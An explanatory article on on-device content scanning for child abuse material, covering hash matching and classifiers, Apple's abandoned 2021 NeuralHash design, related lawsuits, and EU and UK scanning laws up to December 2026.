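# What On-Device Content Scanning Mandates Teach About Monitoring AI

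## What is on-device content scanning?

On-device content scanning automatically checks messages, photographs or files on a user's phone or computer, before an app encrypts them or after it decrypts them. Engineers also call it client-side scanning because it runs on the client, the user's device, rather than on the provider's server. Its main target is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), though the European Union has also considered it for terrorism and organised crime. Apple published a detailed design in 2021 but never launched it, and several governments have tried to make such scanning compulsory. In each case, the obstacle to detection was end-to-end encryption, which prevents providers from searching content on their own servers as they have for years.

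### Why encryption stops the server from scanning

Encryption turns a message into unreadable data, and only someone who holds the right key can turn it back. Almost every online service uses encryption somewhere, so the important difference between services is who holds the keys. *Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, distinguishes three arrangements. Encryption in transit protects data on its way from a browser to a company's server, and the server decrypts what arrives. Encryption at rest protects stored files, but the company may keep a key, as Dropbox does. Under end-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp and Signal use, only the sender and the recipients hold the keys, so the company that routes and stores the data cannot read it.

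A server-side scanner needs access to the unencrypted image. On an end-to-end encrypted service it would receive only ciphertext, and the ciphertext of an illegal image is indistinguishable from that of a legal one. Bhardwaj and Guthoff et al. (2024) note that the major providers scan cloud storage and centralised messaging for CSAM on their servers, but that this is not feasible with end-to-end encryption.

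Providers of encrypted services still have some ways to find abuse. A recipient can report a message, and some apps attach cryptographic proof of who sent it. Providers can also look at unencrypted information such as profile pictures, group names and how often an account sends messages. WhatsApp said in 2021 that it banned more than 300,000 accounts a month for suspected CSAM sharing based on such signals. Kamara and colleagues favour these methods because they leave the encryption intact, but the methods do not search the content of messages that nobody reports. On-device scanning can search those messages because it runs on the user's device, where the content is still readable.

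### The two flows, step by step

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, a critique by fourteen security researchers, set out how scanning works in each location. On a server, with a list of known images, it goes like this:

1. The provider chooses a perceptual hash, a method for reducing an image to a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or re-encodes the picture. It gives the method to a curator, which holds the illegal images and returns a list of their fingerprints.
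2. Users upload or send content, which reaches the server in readable form.
3. The server computes a fingerprint for each item and compares it with the list.
4. Suspect items can go to human reviewers.
5. Depending on local law, the provider reports confirmed matches to the authorities.
6. The curator adds new fingerprints and the cycle continues.

The curators are a few organisations with legal protection to keep material that it would be a crime for anyone else to possess. The US curator is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review each image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the shared list. The report puts the list at more than 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025, shared with 78 companies. The British curator is the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), whose assessors also view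 every item. IWF's *All-time hash data* gives a total of 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025. Some companies also do their own checks. In *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* (2022), Susan Jasper, then head of trust and safety operations at Google, wrote that the company independently reviews every hash it receives before using it.

What happens after a match depends on the company and the country. Google has people review all newly identified CSAM, then removes the material and reports it to NCMEC or another authority. It may also warn the user, restrict some services or close the account, and the user can appeal twice. American law does not require providers to search for CSAM, as *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) explains, but they must report any they become aware of. NCMEC's CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but about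 170,000 of them from companies. About 77% concerned uploads by users outside the United States, and NCMEC passes reports to police in 170 countries and territories.

On-device scanning keeps the curator and the list but moves the comparison to the phone. The provider puts the hash list, or a trained model, in a software update and installs it on every phone, which then checks content before it is encrypted. If nothing matches, little or no information should leave the device. If something matches and the purpose is to report it, the phone has to send some evidence. Abelson and colleagues expect that suspect material would go through a second automated scan on the server and then perhaps to a human reviewer, who would see content meant only for the sender and the recipient.

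In one intermediate design, the phone computes the fingerprint and sends only that to the server for comparison. Kamara and colleagues object that a fingerprint gives away information about the picture, because anyone with access to the server could fingerprint an image of interest and find out who had sent it. A 2021 proposal by Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer uses cryptography so that an encrypted image reveals to the server only whether it matches the list. A third party still learns something about a private message, and the user cannot see what is on the list.

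Scanning on the phone also has engineering disadvantages. The scanner has less computing power than it would on a server, and it must not drain the battery. It has access to only one user's content, whereas a server can compare material across millions of accounts, which is how spam filters improve. Its algorithms are also harder to keep secret, because at least part of the scanner is on a device the user controls.

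### Known images and new ones

An ordinary cryptographic hash identifies an exact file. IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* points out that changing a single pixel gives the file an entirely different hash, so exact hashes are reliable but easy to evade. Perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ, summarise how an image looks, so near-copies produce near-identical fingerprints. The operator decides how close two fingerprints must be to count as a match. *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (Chen, Gan and Yu, 2024) describes the resulting trade-off between robustness and discrimination, in which a looser setting catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated images. Engineers call a match between two different images a collision.

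A perceptual hash can only find pictures that closely resemble ones the curator already has. To find anything else, a provider needs a classifier, a model trained on examples of both targeted and innocent content. The classifier estimates how likely a new item is to belong to the targeted category, and the operator sets the score above which it raises an alarm. Classifiers are usually the better tool for video and text, but they make more errors than hash matching, which only checks whether two pictures are nearly identical. A classifier has to decide whether an unfamiliar picture belongs to a category that depends on age, setting and purpose, much of which the pixels do not show.

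How much each method contributes depends on whether one counts reports or distinct images. Jasper put the share of Google's reported imagery that matched known CSAM at about 90%. Kamara and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Elie Bursztein and colleagues in which 84% of reported images had been reported only once, which suggests that most of the material is new. Both figures can be right because the same pictures circulate for years (images of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC), so a small number of known images can account for most reports while most distinct images appear only once. Google's figure also reflects its tools, since a company that searches mainly by hash will mainly find images already on the hash list.

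### One family photograph

A case from San Francisco shows the two methods at work on the same picture. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) reports that in February 2021 a father it calls Mark photographed an infection in his toddler's groin to track its progress. His wife then called a nurse, who asked the couple to send pictures before a video consultation. Mark's Android phone automatically backed up the photographs to Google's cloud, and Google scanned them on its servers.

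Barring a chance collision, hash matching would have missed Mark's pictures, because they were new and so weren't in any database of known abuse images. A classifier that Google had introduced in 2018 to find new abuse images flagged his pictures. Under Google's procedure, a human moderator would then have confirmed the finding. Google disabled Mark's account two days after he took the pictures. The police obtained search warrants for everything in it, including his location history and messages, and the investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. Google still refused to restore the account.

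Jasper wrote in October 2022 that Google's systems recognise benign pictures such as a child in the bath. Mark's pictures were harder to recognise as benign, and the reporter, who saw them, thought the decision to flag them understandable. They were innocent because a parent had taken them out of worry about a sick child, but the pictures did not show that. Human review did not clear him either. Google said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness.

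An image flagged by a classifier can also end up on the shared hash list. NCMEC staff add newly confirmed abuse images to the list, and every participating company then matches further copies automatically. The New York Times does not report that Mark's pictures were added, but his wife deleted her copies when she learned how the list grows.

### Warning, block or report

A match can lead to a warning that only the user sees, a block that stops the content from being sent or opened, or a report to someone outside the conversation. The detection software may be identical in all three cases, but the consequences for the person flagged are very different.

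Warnings are already in everyday use. Apple's Sensitive Content Warning, an optional setting for adults, runs a classifier on the device and blurs pictures that may contain nudity, gore or violence. Apple receives no indication that the classifier found anything. Mark's wife had received his photographs on her iPhone. With this setting on, the phone would probably blur such a picture, she would choose to view it, and the mistake would have no further consequences.

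Apple's Communication Safety, the version for children, falls between a warning and a block. It blurs the picture and offers help, and a child under 13 cannot view it until a parent enters a passcode. Again Apple learns nothing by default, and someone in the conversation decides whether to involve an outsider. In Apple's current software, a child who receives nudity in an iMessage or a FaceTime video call can report the sender, which sends the picture to Apple, and Apple may forward it to the police.

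A full block removes the choice. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes hash matching as a way to prevent the upload, download, viewing or sharing of illegal content. Mistakenly blocking a lawful message is a nuisance or censorship, depending on the message, while a mistaken report can put an innocent person under police investigation, as it did with Mark.

Kamara and colleagues distinguish scanning systems by who learns the result. They argue that end-to-end encryption may keep its promise if only the user learns it, but not if the server does too. They add that a hash list stored on millions of phones is a security weakness in either case. Abelson and colleagues give the distinction less weight, arguing that their criticisms apply whoever is notified. This is persuasive for the security risks, since the scanner and its list are on the phone either way. It is less persuasive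 for false alarms, which might only blur a photograph when the user alone is notified but can lead to a search warrant when the result is reported. Much of the public debate misses this difference, with one side defending a feature that warns users and the other attacking a system that reports them.

### Words for a scanner's mistakes

The debate over accuracy relies on a few terms that are easy to mix up.

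| Term | Meaning for a scanner |
|---|---|
| False positive | A harmless item that the scanner flags |
| False negative | A targeted item that the scanner misses |
| False positive rate | Of all the harmless items scanned, the share flagged |
| Precision | Of all the items flagged, the share that really are targeted content |
| Base rate | Of everything scanned, the share that is targeted content |

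The glossary that Ofcom published in May 2026 defines all of these except the base rate. The omission matters because readers need the base rate to work out precision from the false positive rate. Jasper describes Google's false positive rate as "incredibly low", which means that the system rarely flags a harmless picture. Many of the pictures it flags could still be harmless, because where targeted content is rare, harmless items outnumber it so heavily that even a tiny share of them can make up a large part of everything flagged.

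All of these measures also need somebody to decide what an item really is. Google stood by its decision on Mark's photographs and the police found no crime, so the same alarm is correct by Google's judgment and a false positive by the police's. A published precision figure means little unless readers know who labeled the items and whether alarms were counted before or after human review.

### Why a scanner is a machine-learning monitor

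Writers differ on how much of this is machine learning. Abelson and colleagues use the term only for classifiers, while Kamara and colleagues treat hash matching and classifiers as two branches of it. The difference matters little for monitoring, because both methods take in an image and produce an automatic judgement that is sometimes wrong.

The scanner applies that judgement to everyone who uses the service, without a warrant or any prior suspicion, and nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. A few have a strong interest in making it fail. Spam filters have faced the same problem for two decades, and may need daily updates to keep up as senders adapt. Antivirus software faces opponents too, but the device's owner wants that scan to succeed, and may not if the scanner reports its owner.

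AI companies also check everyone to catch a few people, some of whom are trying to evade detection. They use misuse classifiers, which are models that check users' prompts and the system's answers for prohibited requests. Unlike an on-device scanner, the classifier usually stays on the company's servers, where users can test it with repeated prompts but cannot inspect its internals.

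## How did Apple's 2021 scanning system work, and why was it dropped?

On 5 August 2021, Apple announced a plan to scan photos on its customers' phones. It paused the plan on 3 September and dropped it in December 2022 without switching the system on. No law required Apple to build it. iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage, was not yet end-to-end encrypted in 2021, so the company held the keys to the pictures and could have scanned them on its servers, as other companies do. Apple objected to that method in its *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), arguing that scanning everything in the cloud creates a privacy risk for every user, while under its own design it would learn only about accounts that held a collection of known CSAM.

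Apple documented the design unusually well. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) summarizes it for ordinary readers, and a threat model for security specialists (Apple, 2021) describes how the system might fail or be misused.

### Following one photo

Suppose a user with iCloud Photos switched on takes a picture. Before uploading it, the phone computes a fingerprint with NeuralHash, Apple's perceptual hash. A neural network first turns the picture into a long series of numbers that describe how it looks, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. A fixed set of planes cuts through that space, and each bit of the fingerprint records which side of one plane the point is on. The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021) describes this technique, which is called hyperplane locality-sensitive hashing. A slightly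 cropped, resized or black-and-white copy produces nearly the same numbers, so its point usually falls on the same side of every plane and the copy gets the same fingerprint.

The two fingerprints must be identical to count as a match. With other perceptual hashes, the operator can choose how similar two fingerprints must be, but the cryptography in Apple's system can only test whether they are equal. The system can therefore recognize an altered copy of an image only if NeuralHash gives it the same fingerprint as the original. Apple stressed that NeuralHash is not a classifier and was not trained on abuse images.

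The phone compares the fingerprint with a hash list that it cannot read. Before putting the list in the operating system, Apple blinds it, which means scrambling it with a secret key that stays on Apple's servers. Blinding stops users from finding out which images are on the list.

Apple used private set intersection to compare a readable fingerprint with an unreadable list. This family of cryptographic methods lets two parties find the items their lists share without revealing the rest. Two hospitals could use it to find the patients they have in common, for example. In Apple's version, only Apple's server gets the result. The phone combines the photo's fingerprint with an entry from the scrambled list to make an encryption key, then uses the key to lock a small package of data. The server can rebuild the key with its own secret and open the package only if the photo is on the list. The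 phone does the same work whether or not the photo is on the list, so neither the phone nor its owner can tell whether there was a match.

Apple called the package a safety voucher. It contains the photo's NeuralHash and a "visual derivative", such as a low-resolution copy. The phone uploads a voucher with every photo it sends, whatever the photo shows.

Behind that lock, a second layer of encryption still protects the voucher's contents. The key to this layer belongs to the account, and Apple does not have it. Each voucher carries one piece of the key, and the server can assemble the key only when it has enough pieces from matching photos, a technique called threshold secret sharing. In Apple's example, someone splits a secret into a thousand shares with a threshold of ten, so any ten shares recover the secret and nine reveal nothing.

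Fewer shares than the threshold reveal nothing about the secret, and the usual way to achieve this is simple geometry. If the threshold is two, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on the line. A single point doesn't reveal the secret, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. A second point fixes the line and therefore the secret. Higher thresholds use curves that take more points to pin down.

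Apple expected to start with a threshold of 30 images, which it calculated from a deliberately pessimistic assumption about NeuralHash's error rate. The combination of the two techniques was new. Decentralized Thoughts (2021), a blog on cryptography and distributed systems, describes it as a private set intersection that reveals the overlap only if it is large enough.

Even without reading any vouchers, Apple might have learned how many matches an account had by counting the outer locks its server could open. To prevent this, the phone randomly replaces some vouchers with dummies containing only noise. Below the threshold, the server cannot distinguish dummies from real matches, so Apple cannot tell how many matches are real.

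If our photo is the account's only match, nothing further happens. Once an account passes the threshold, the server can read all of its matching vouchers, but not the others. It then checks the low-resolution copies against the known images with a different perceptual hash. Pictures that match again go to Apple's reviewers.

Apple's two documents describe the reviewers' job differently. According to the summary, reviewers would confirm that there was a match. But Apple had no copies of the original images to compare with, and according to the threat model, reviewers would decide only whether the pictures were CSAM. If they were, the reviewers would disable the account and Apple would report the user to NCMEC. The user could appeal to get the account back.

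These measures protect privacy but reduce detection. Apple would never detect someone with only a handful of known images, or someone with thousands of new ones. Apple was open about the first limit and said throughout that it was looking for collections.

### What each safeguard was for

Apple could not check the hash list because American law does not let it hold the images behind the hashes. The threat model therefore assumes that harmless pictures might get onto the list, either because a child-safety organisation made a mistake or because somebody pressured it. Several of the safeguards follow from that assumption.

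| Safeguard | What it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Each entry had to come independently from child-safety organisations under at least two different governments | One government, or one organisation's mistake, putting other images on the list |
| The list, the threshold and the matching software came only with the operating system, in the same version for every user | Apple giving a particular person a different list or a lower threshold |
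| Apple would publish a fingerprint of the whole list, and users could compare it with the one on their phone | Secret changes to the list |
| Outside auditors could check how Apple had assembled the list | Apple adding or removing entries |
| Scanning covered only photos bound for iCloud Photos | A search of everything on the phone |
| Apple could read nothing below the threshold | Accusations based on one or two chance matches |
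| A second perceptual hash ran on the server | Someone framing a user with harmless pictures doctored to match the list |
| People reviewed every case before a report | Reports caused by software errors or by wrong entries on the list |

The doctored pictures were a real concern, since outsiders produced collisions in NeuralHash within weeks of the announcement.

The threshold is the strongest of these safeguards because cryptography enforces it. As long as the software on the phone works as Apple described, no Apple employee can read a voucher from an account below the threshold, even if ordered to. The restriction to iCloud photos depends only on how Apple wrote the software, which Apple could change in any update. Apple answered that security researchers can inspect the code and would notice such a change.

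If Apple changed a single entry in the list, the published fingerprint would change too, so users could be confident that everyone had the same list and that nobody had altered it quietly. They still could not tell what was on it. For that they would depend on the auditors, who would visit Apple and verify that the list contained only entries common to the participating organisations. The auditors would not see any images or raw hashes, so they could confirm that Apple had combined the lists correctly but not that the pictures behind the hashes were CSAM.

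The rule about two governments also has a gap, because it protects only against one government acting alone. Apple did not claim more for it than that. If two governments agreed to add the same picture, its hash would go onto the phone, and human review would be the remaining defence. Apple thought this defence was strong because its reviewers would see that the picture was not CSAM and would file no report, so a government would have to corrupt them too. In the August documents, Apple named only one of the organisations that would supply hashes, NCMEC.

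Some of the early criticism was about this kind of assurance. *The Broken Promise of Apple’s Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (Boston University, 2021), published five days after the announcement, acknowledged that ordinary CSAM scanning was no more accountable than Apple's. But it argued that ordinary scanning does not claim to offer users privacy, and that Apple's claims about privacy and security were unconvincing without mechanisms to hold the company to them. It said cryptography could supply some of those mechanisms. The audits and published fingerprints in the threat model partly address this complaint.

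Apple ultimately relied on a promise to resist government demands. It wrote in its FAQ that it had refused such demands before and would not agree to any government's request to expand the system.

### Communication Safety, the other scanner

Much of the public argument in August 2021 confused Apple's CSAM detection with Communication Safety, its nudity warning for children. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021) points out that Apple had announced three changes at once, on the same web page. The third added guidance to Siri and Search for people who looked for help or for abuse material. Communication Safety also analyses pictures on the phone, but it uses a classifier instead of a hash list.

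The 2021 version covered only pictures that a child sent or received in Apple's Messages app. A parent had to turn it on, and it could not run on an adult's account. The child would see two warnings and could back out after either one without anyone else finding out. Apple planned to notify the parents of a child under 13 who continued past both. The notification would not include the picture, and neither Apple nor the police would learn of it.

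Because so little leaves the phone, Apple could use a less accurate classifier here and did not need thresholds or vouchers. If the classifier wrongly flagged a picture for a 15-year-old, the child would click through and see something harmless. A younger child's parents might get a needless notification, but they could look at the picture, which would still be on the child's phone.

The parental notifications drew criticism because even an accurate one, though harmless in most families, could endanger a child with abusive parents. Apple replied in its FAQ that the feature applied only to sexually explicit pictures and would not affect text messages, which children could still use to seek help. That reply addresses whether children could contact someone, but not how a violent parent might react to a notification.

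Apple kept Communication Safety and first released it in December 2021. By August 2023, the company had turned it on by default for all child accounts and extended it to video, FaceTime messages and AirDrop, which sends files between nearby devices. Other developers could build it into their apps. Apple still gets no report unless a child chooses to send one.

### From pause to abandonment

Opposition to CSAM detection came quickly. The digital-rights group EFF joined the Center for Democracy and Technology and more than 90 other organisations in a letter asking Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, to stop. They feared that governments or others would use the new features to censor protected speech, and that the features would threaten privacy and security worldwide. Apple offered to appoint an independent auditor, but according to Fortune (2021) the outcry continued. On 3 September Apple said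 it would take "additional time over the coming months" to collect opinions and make improvements.

Child-safety organisations, by contrast, objected to the pause. Thorn (2021), which develops technology against child abuse, called it disappointing because Apple had given no new timetable, and asked for one, but Apple never provided it. IAPP's *Apple removes CSAM references from its website* (2021) reports that Apple removed the plan from its website in December 2021, although a spokesman said "nothing has changed". Apple dropped the plan a year later. Cult of Mac quotes the only explanation the company gave at the time: "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data."

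Apple explained its decision more fully in August 2023, after a new campaign group, Heat Initiative, told Cook that it was about to go public with its demands. Its chief executive, Sarah Gardner, wrote that Apple's plan had shown that privacy and child safety could coexist. She added that finding and removing the images also protects the privacy of the people abused in them. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied the next day that after consulting widely, Apple had found no practical way to build the system "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users" (Apple, 2023).

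Neuenschwander gave three main reasons. Scanning everyone's stored data would create new openings for data thieves, at a time when breaches were increasing. It would also invite demands to search for other kinds of content, in encrypted messages as well as in photos, and users would have no way of knowing whether the system had been used against political activity or religion. Finally, scanners make mistakes, and on other platforms they had caught innocent parents who had shared normal pictures of their babies.

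The last reason is weak against Apple's own design. The best-known cases of that kind, such as Google's flagging of Mark's medical photographs, involved classifiers looking for new images, and in 2021 Apple had told parents that it was not looking for such pictures. The point about data thieves also fits ordinary cloud scanning better than a system in which Apple could read nothing from most accounts. The slippery slope is the serious objection, and it is striking mainly because Apple had rejected it two years earlier. In its 2021 FAQ, Apple answered "No" when asked whether governments could force it to add other images to the list. In 2023 Neuenschwander asked how users could be assured that a surveillance tool had not been reconfigured. He did not mention the two-government rule, the published fingerprint or the audits, so he identified no flaw in them. Apple seems to have stopped believing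 that technical safeguards of this kind could provide that assurance.

Another possible explanation is that Apple changed course because NeuralHash was apparently not as good as Microsoft's PhotoDNA. The law professor Eric Goldman suggests this in *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*, but he offers no evidence for it, and Neuenschwander did not mention it.

Heat Initiative was not persuaded and took its campaign public. AppleInsider's *Child safety advocacy group launches campaign against Apple* describes a website where visitors could send a ready-made email to Apple's executives. The group wanted Apple to detect, report and remove abuse images in iCloud, and to give users a proper way to report them. Apple has moved a little on user reporting by letting children report nude pictures they receive. But it has moved away from detection, and now offers end-to-end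 encryption for iCloud photos, which rules out scanning them on its servers.

### The lawsuits

Because Apple published a design and then withdrew it, critics could accuse the company of showing it was willing to scan and then choosing not to. Goldman thinks the episode guaranteed pressure from governments and victims.

The largest case began in December 2024, according to Law360's docket page *Amy et al v Apple Inc* (2024). Two people using the names Amy and Jessica sued in federal court in California over images of their childhood abuse, which they said other people stored and shared on iCloud. They sought to represent 2,680 victims and estimated damages at up to $32.8 billion, according to 凤凰网科技's *躲过328亿美元天价赔偿* (2026), citing Reuters. They mainly argued that iCloud was defectively designed because Apple could safely have used existing tools to detect known CSAM but did not.

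Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case on 13 July 2026. She based her decision on Section 230, the American law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. She reasoned that a tool that detects CSAM has to examine what users store, so a legal duty to use one would treat Apple as the publisher of that material, which Section 230 does not allow. The plaintiffs relied on an earlier ruling against Twitter over its faulty system for reporting abuse, but Wise said that case was different because Twitter could repair a reporting system without monitoring anybody's posts. She also found that Apple had not broken its duty to report CSAM to NCMEC, because that duty covers only material a company has found.

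Wise was uncomfortable with the result, writing that the victims "deserve better" and that if lawmakers want companies to act, they have to require it. Goldman objects that she passed too quickly over the drawbacks of compulsory scanning. Her opinion mentions encryption only twice, although he considers it central to Apple's choices, and he argues that forcing companies to scan private files would give criminals and governments a new way to get at them. The plaintiffs cannot file the same case again. One of their lawyers said in an email that they were evaluating their options, according to *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026), a CNN story republished by BNN Bloomberg. Goldman expects the case to go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

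West Virginia's attorney general also sued Apple in February 2026 under consumer protection law, accusing it of business practices that shield CSAM (Sellers, 2026, *A West Virginia lawsuit against Apple will remain in West Virginia courts*). The case moved to federal court but returned to state court in July 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court*). Wise's ruling does not bind the state courts, but Section 230 applies there too and Apple can raise the same defence.

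## Which governments have tried to require scanning, and what is now law?

When Judge Wise dismissed the case against Apple, she left it to lawmakers to decide whether to require scanning. The European Union and the United Kingdom have both tried to require it, but as of 5 December 2026, neither makes any company scan end-to-end encrypted messages. EU law allows providers to scan private messages that they can already read, but does not oblige them to. British law lets Ofcom order a service to look for CSAM in private messages, but Ofcom has not yet announced any technology that it could order a company to use.

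### From detection orders to voluntary scanning

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse on 11 May 2022. Its main measure was the detection order, which would let an authority compel a messaging or hosting service to search its users' content for known abuse images, new ones and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes. The draft also covered end-to-end encrypted services, through client-side scanning (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). Opponents called the proposal "Chat Control".

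An order would have targeted a service rather than a suspect, so if WhatsApp had received one, the scanner would have checked the messages of everyone the order covered, nearly all of them innocent. Pingen (2025), in *CSAM Regulation*, reports that campaign groups, academics and several governments warned this would amount to blanket surveillance, even inside encrypted channels.

The elected Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, must both agree before a proposal like this becomes law. Parliament settled its position in November 2023. It rejected scanning encrypted messages and accepted detection orders only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a judicial authority's approval.

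The governments took two years longer to agree. Denmark, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2025, first tried to revive compulsory detection orders, including for encrypted services. Germany and several other states resisted, and Denmark gave up the attempt in the autumn. On 26 November 2025 the Council agreed a text without detection orders. It would require platforms to assess how abusers might misuse their services and to reduce the risk. It would also sort services into three risk categories, and could require the riskiest to help develop protective technology. The temporary rules that let companies scan voluntarily would become permanent.

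Parliament, usually the more protective of privacy, wants compulsory detection that targets particular users and needs a judge's approval. The governments no longer want to make scanning compulsory, but they want companies to be free to scan everybody. Parliament's version would therefore intrude less on users who aren't suspected of anything, even though it is compulsory.

### How the temporary rules lapsed and came back

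Voluntary scanning needs a legal basis because the EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications. The Council of the EU (2026) explains in a note of 22 June that the directive began to cover internet messaging services in December 2020, so companies that had been scanning private messages could no longer lawfully do so. Legislators then passed a temporary exception that applied from August 2021, and later extended it to 3 April 2026. The exception never required companies to scan. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo scan voluntarily.

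In December 2025 the Commission asked to extend the exception by two years. The governments agreed, but Parliament would accept only a much narrower exception, and two rounds of talks in March 2026 failed. On 26 March, Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, and the exception expired a week later.

Reviving the expired law took an unusual procedure. On 18 June, Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, told the heads of government that it was time to look for an agreement at second reading, the stage at which Parliament votes on a text the Council has already adopted. Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, pointed out in the June note that nobody can extend a law that has expired, so the Council would have to adopt the whole text again as a new regulation. This had never been done after a rejection by Parliament.

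Second reading favours the Council because, under the EU treaties, Parliament can then reject or amend the Council's text only with a majority of all its members, including those who are absent. Parliament has 720 members, so the 311 votes cast against the extension in March would not have been enough. Rudl calls the way Metsola got the rules through Parliament a political manoeuvre, and it has made Parliament's negotiators wary of being bypassed again.

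The result is Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, which Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported on 23 July. It is valid until 3 April 2028 and expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted communications. Meta can therefore rely on it to scan messages it can read on its servers, but not to put a scanner into WhatsApp's encrypted chats.

### What the permanent EU law might contain

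Parliament, the Council and the Commission have been negotiating the permanent law since 9 December 2025 in trilogues, meetings where they merge their separate versions into one text. They have provisionally agreed on most of it. A new agency, the EU Centre, would keep a central database of verified fingerprints and pass companies' reports to the police.

They have also reached a provisional agreement on encryption, but accounts of it differ. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), from the anoni.net community, describes encrypted content as provisionally out of scope. According to the Council's June note, encrypted communications remain within the regulation's scope, but the regulation must not weaken or circumvent cybersecurity measures, and it creates no obligation to decrypt data or to create access to end-to-end encrypted data.

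Under the Council's wording, a service like Signal might still have to assess the risk of abuse and take measures of its own choosing, but no authority could make it open its users' messages. The wording is less clear about a scanner that checks a picture before the app encrypts it. A government could argue that the wording allows such a scanner because it decrypts nothing. Critics of client-side scanning would call it a clear case of circumvention, and theirs is the better reading, since the scanner exists to reveal what the encryption would otherwise hide.

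Most of the remaining dispute concerns private messages that providers can read. In the spring, Cyprus proposed a compromise that would let authorities order searches of public content through a light procedure, but order searches of private content only for specific users. Companies could keep searching everyone's private content voluntarily if they notified the EU Centre, though national authorities could suspend those searches. Parliament remained very critical of the voluntary searches, even for known images.

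Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that the sixth trilogue, on 29 September, ended without agreement on scanning private chats. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament for the German Pirate Party and one of the law's most persistent opponents, welcomed the outcome in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* and credited Parliament's firmness and pressure from civil society.

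The governments also disagree among themselves. *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), from the Chinese edition of the anoni.net digest, summarises a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November that describes three camps. At least nine countries want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. A few would leave out grooming, and some would allow only known images. France and Hungary treat grooming as a red line. The French representative described giving up encrypted content as a concession the governments had already made to Parliament.

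Limiting searches to known images, as Parliament wants, would let companies rely on hash matching instead of classifiers, which make more errors.

Ireland, which took over the chair in July, considered bypassing Parliament's negotiators by bringing the leaders of the political groups into the talks. According to the cable, the chair had reached compromises with the lead negotiator, Javier Zarzalejos, that the other groups' negotiators would not support. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told netzpolitik.org, the German news site Rudl writes for, that this strategy worried her. Ireland denied contacting the group leaders.

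A newer leak casts doubt on the encryption agreement. On 1 December the French outlet Contexte published a negotiating document that, according to the German Bar Association, contains an Irish proposal to drop the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The association warns that companies could then scan messages on the device before encryption, Reuter reports. The proposal would not bring back compulsory detection orders, but if a company such as WhatsApp chose to install a scanner, its users would be just as subject to it as if an authority had ordered it.

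The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss the negotiating mandate. The day before, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) publicised an open letter in which nearly 600 security and privacy scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. The negotiators hope to finish at the next trilogue on 8 December. If they don't, they have until April 2028 under the temporary regulation.

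### Britain's power over private messages

British law already includes a power to compel scanning. Under section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can give a service a Technology Notice requiring it to use accredited technology to find child sexual exploitation and abuse content and quickly take it down, or to prevent people from encountering it. This power covers content "whether communicated publicly or privately", whereas the equivalent power over terrorism covers only content communicated publicly. Ofcom can also require a company to use its best endeavours to develop or find suitable technology.

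The sections that create this power don't mention encryption. But they require a company under a notice to make any changes to the design or operation of its service that are needed for the technology to work effectively. An encrypted service would presumably have to put a scanner in its app, weaken its encryption or stop serving British users.

Before issuing a notice, Ofcom obtains a report from a "skilled person", an expert it appoints. It then sends the company a warning that describes the proposed technology, and gives it time to respond. Finally, it decides whether the notice is necessary and proportionate. It has to consider how common the illegal content is on the service, how much harm the content does, how the notice would affect free expression, privacy and journalists' sources, and whether something less intrusive would significantly reduce the content. A notice to use accredited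 technology can last up to 36 months, and the company can appeal.

Two of the rules listed above are weaker than they appear. When Ofcom orders a company to develop technology, the Act does not require Ofcom to give particular consideration to free expression, privacy, journalism or less intrusive alternatives. This makes some sense, because nobody can assess the privacy effects of a tool that does not exist. But a company could spend years building a scanner before Ofcom had to weigh whether the company's users should be subject to it. The second weakness is that, after reviewing how a company has complied, Ofcom can issue a further notice without a new expert report or a new warning, although it must consult the company and judge again whether the notice is proportionate.

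In December 2024, Ofcom began consulting on how to use the power (*Technology Notices*, 2024). The consultation drew more than 800 responses, of which 782 were linked to a campaign, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation. Ofcom published the final guidance on 8 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications released guidance on technology notices*). The Act requires Ofcom to consider this guidance when deciding whether to issue a notice, and to keep it under review. The guidance cannot narrow the Act, so no passage on encryption could permanently exempt Signal or WhatsApp.

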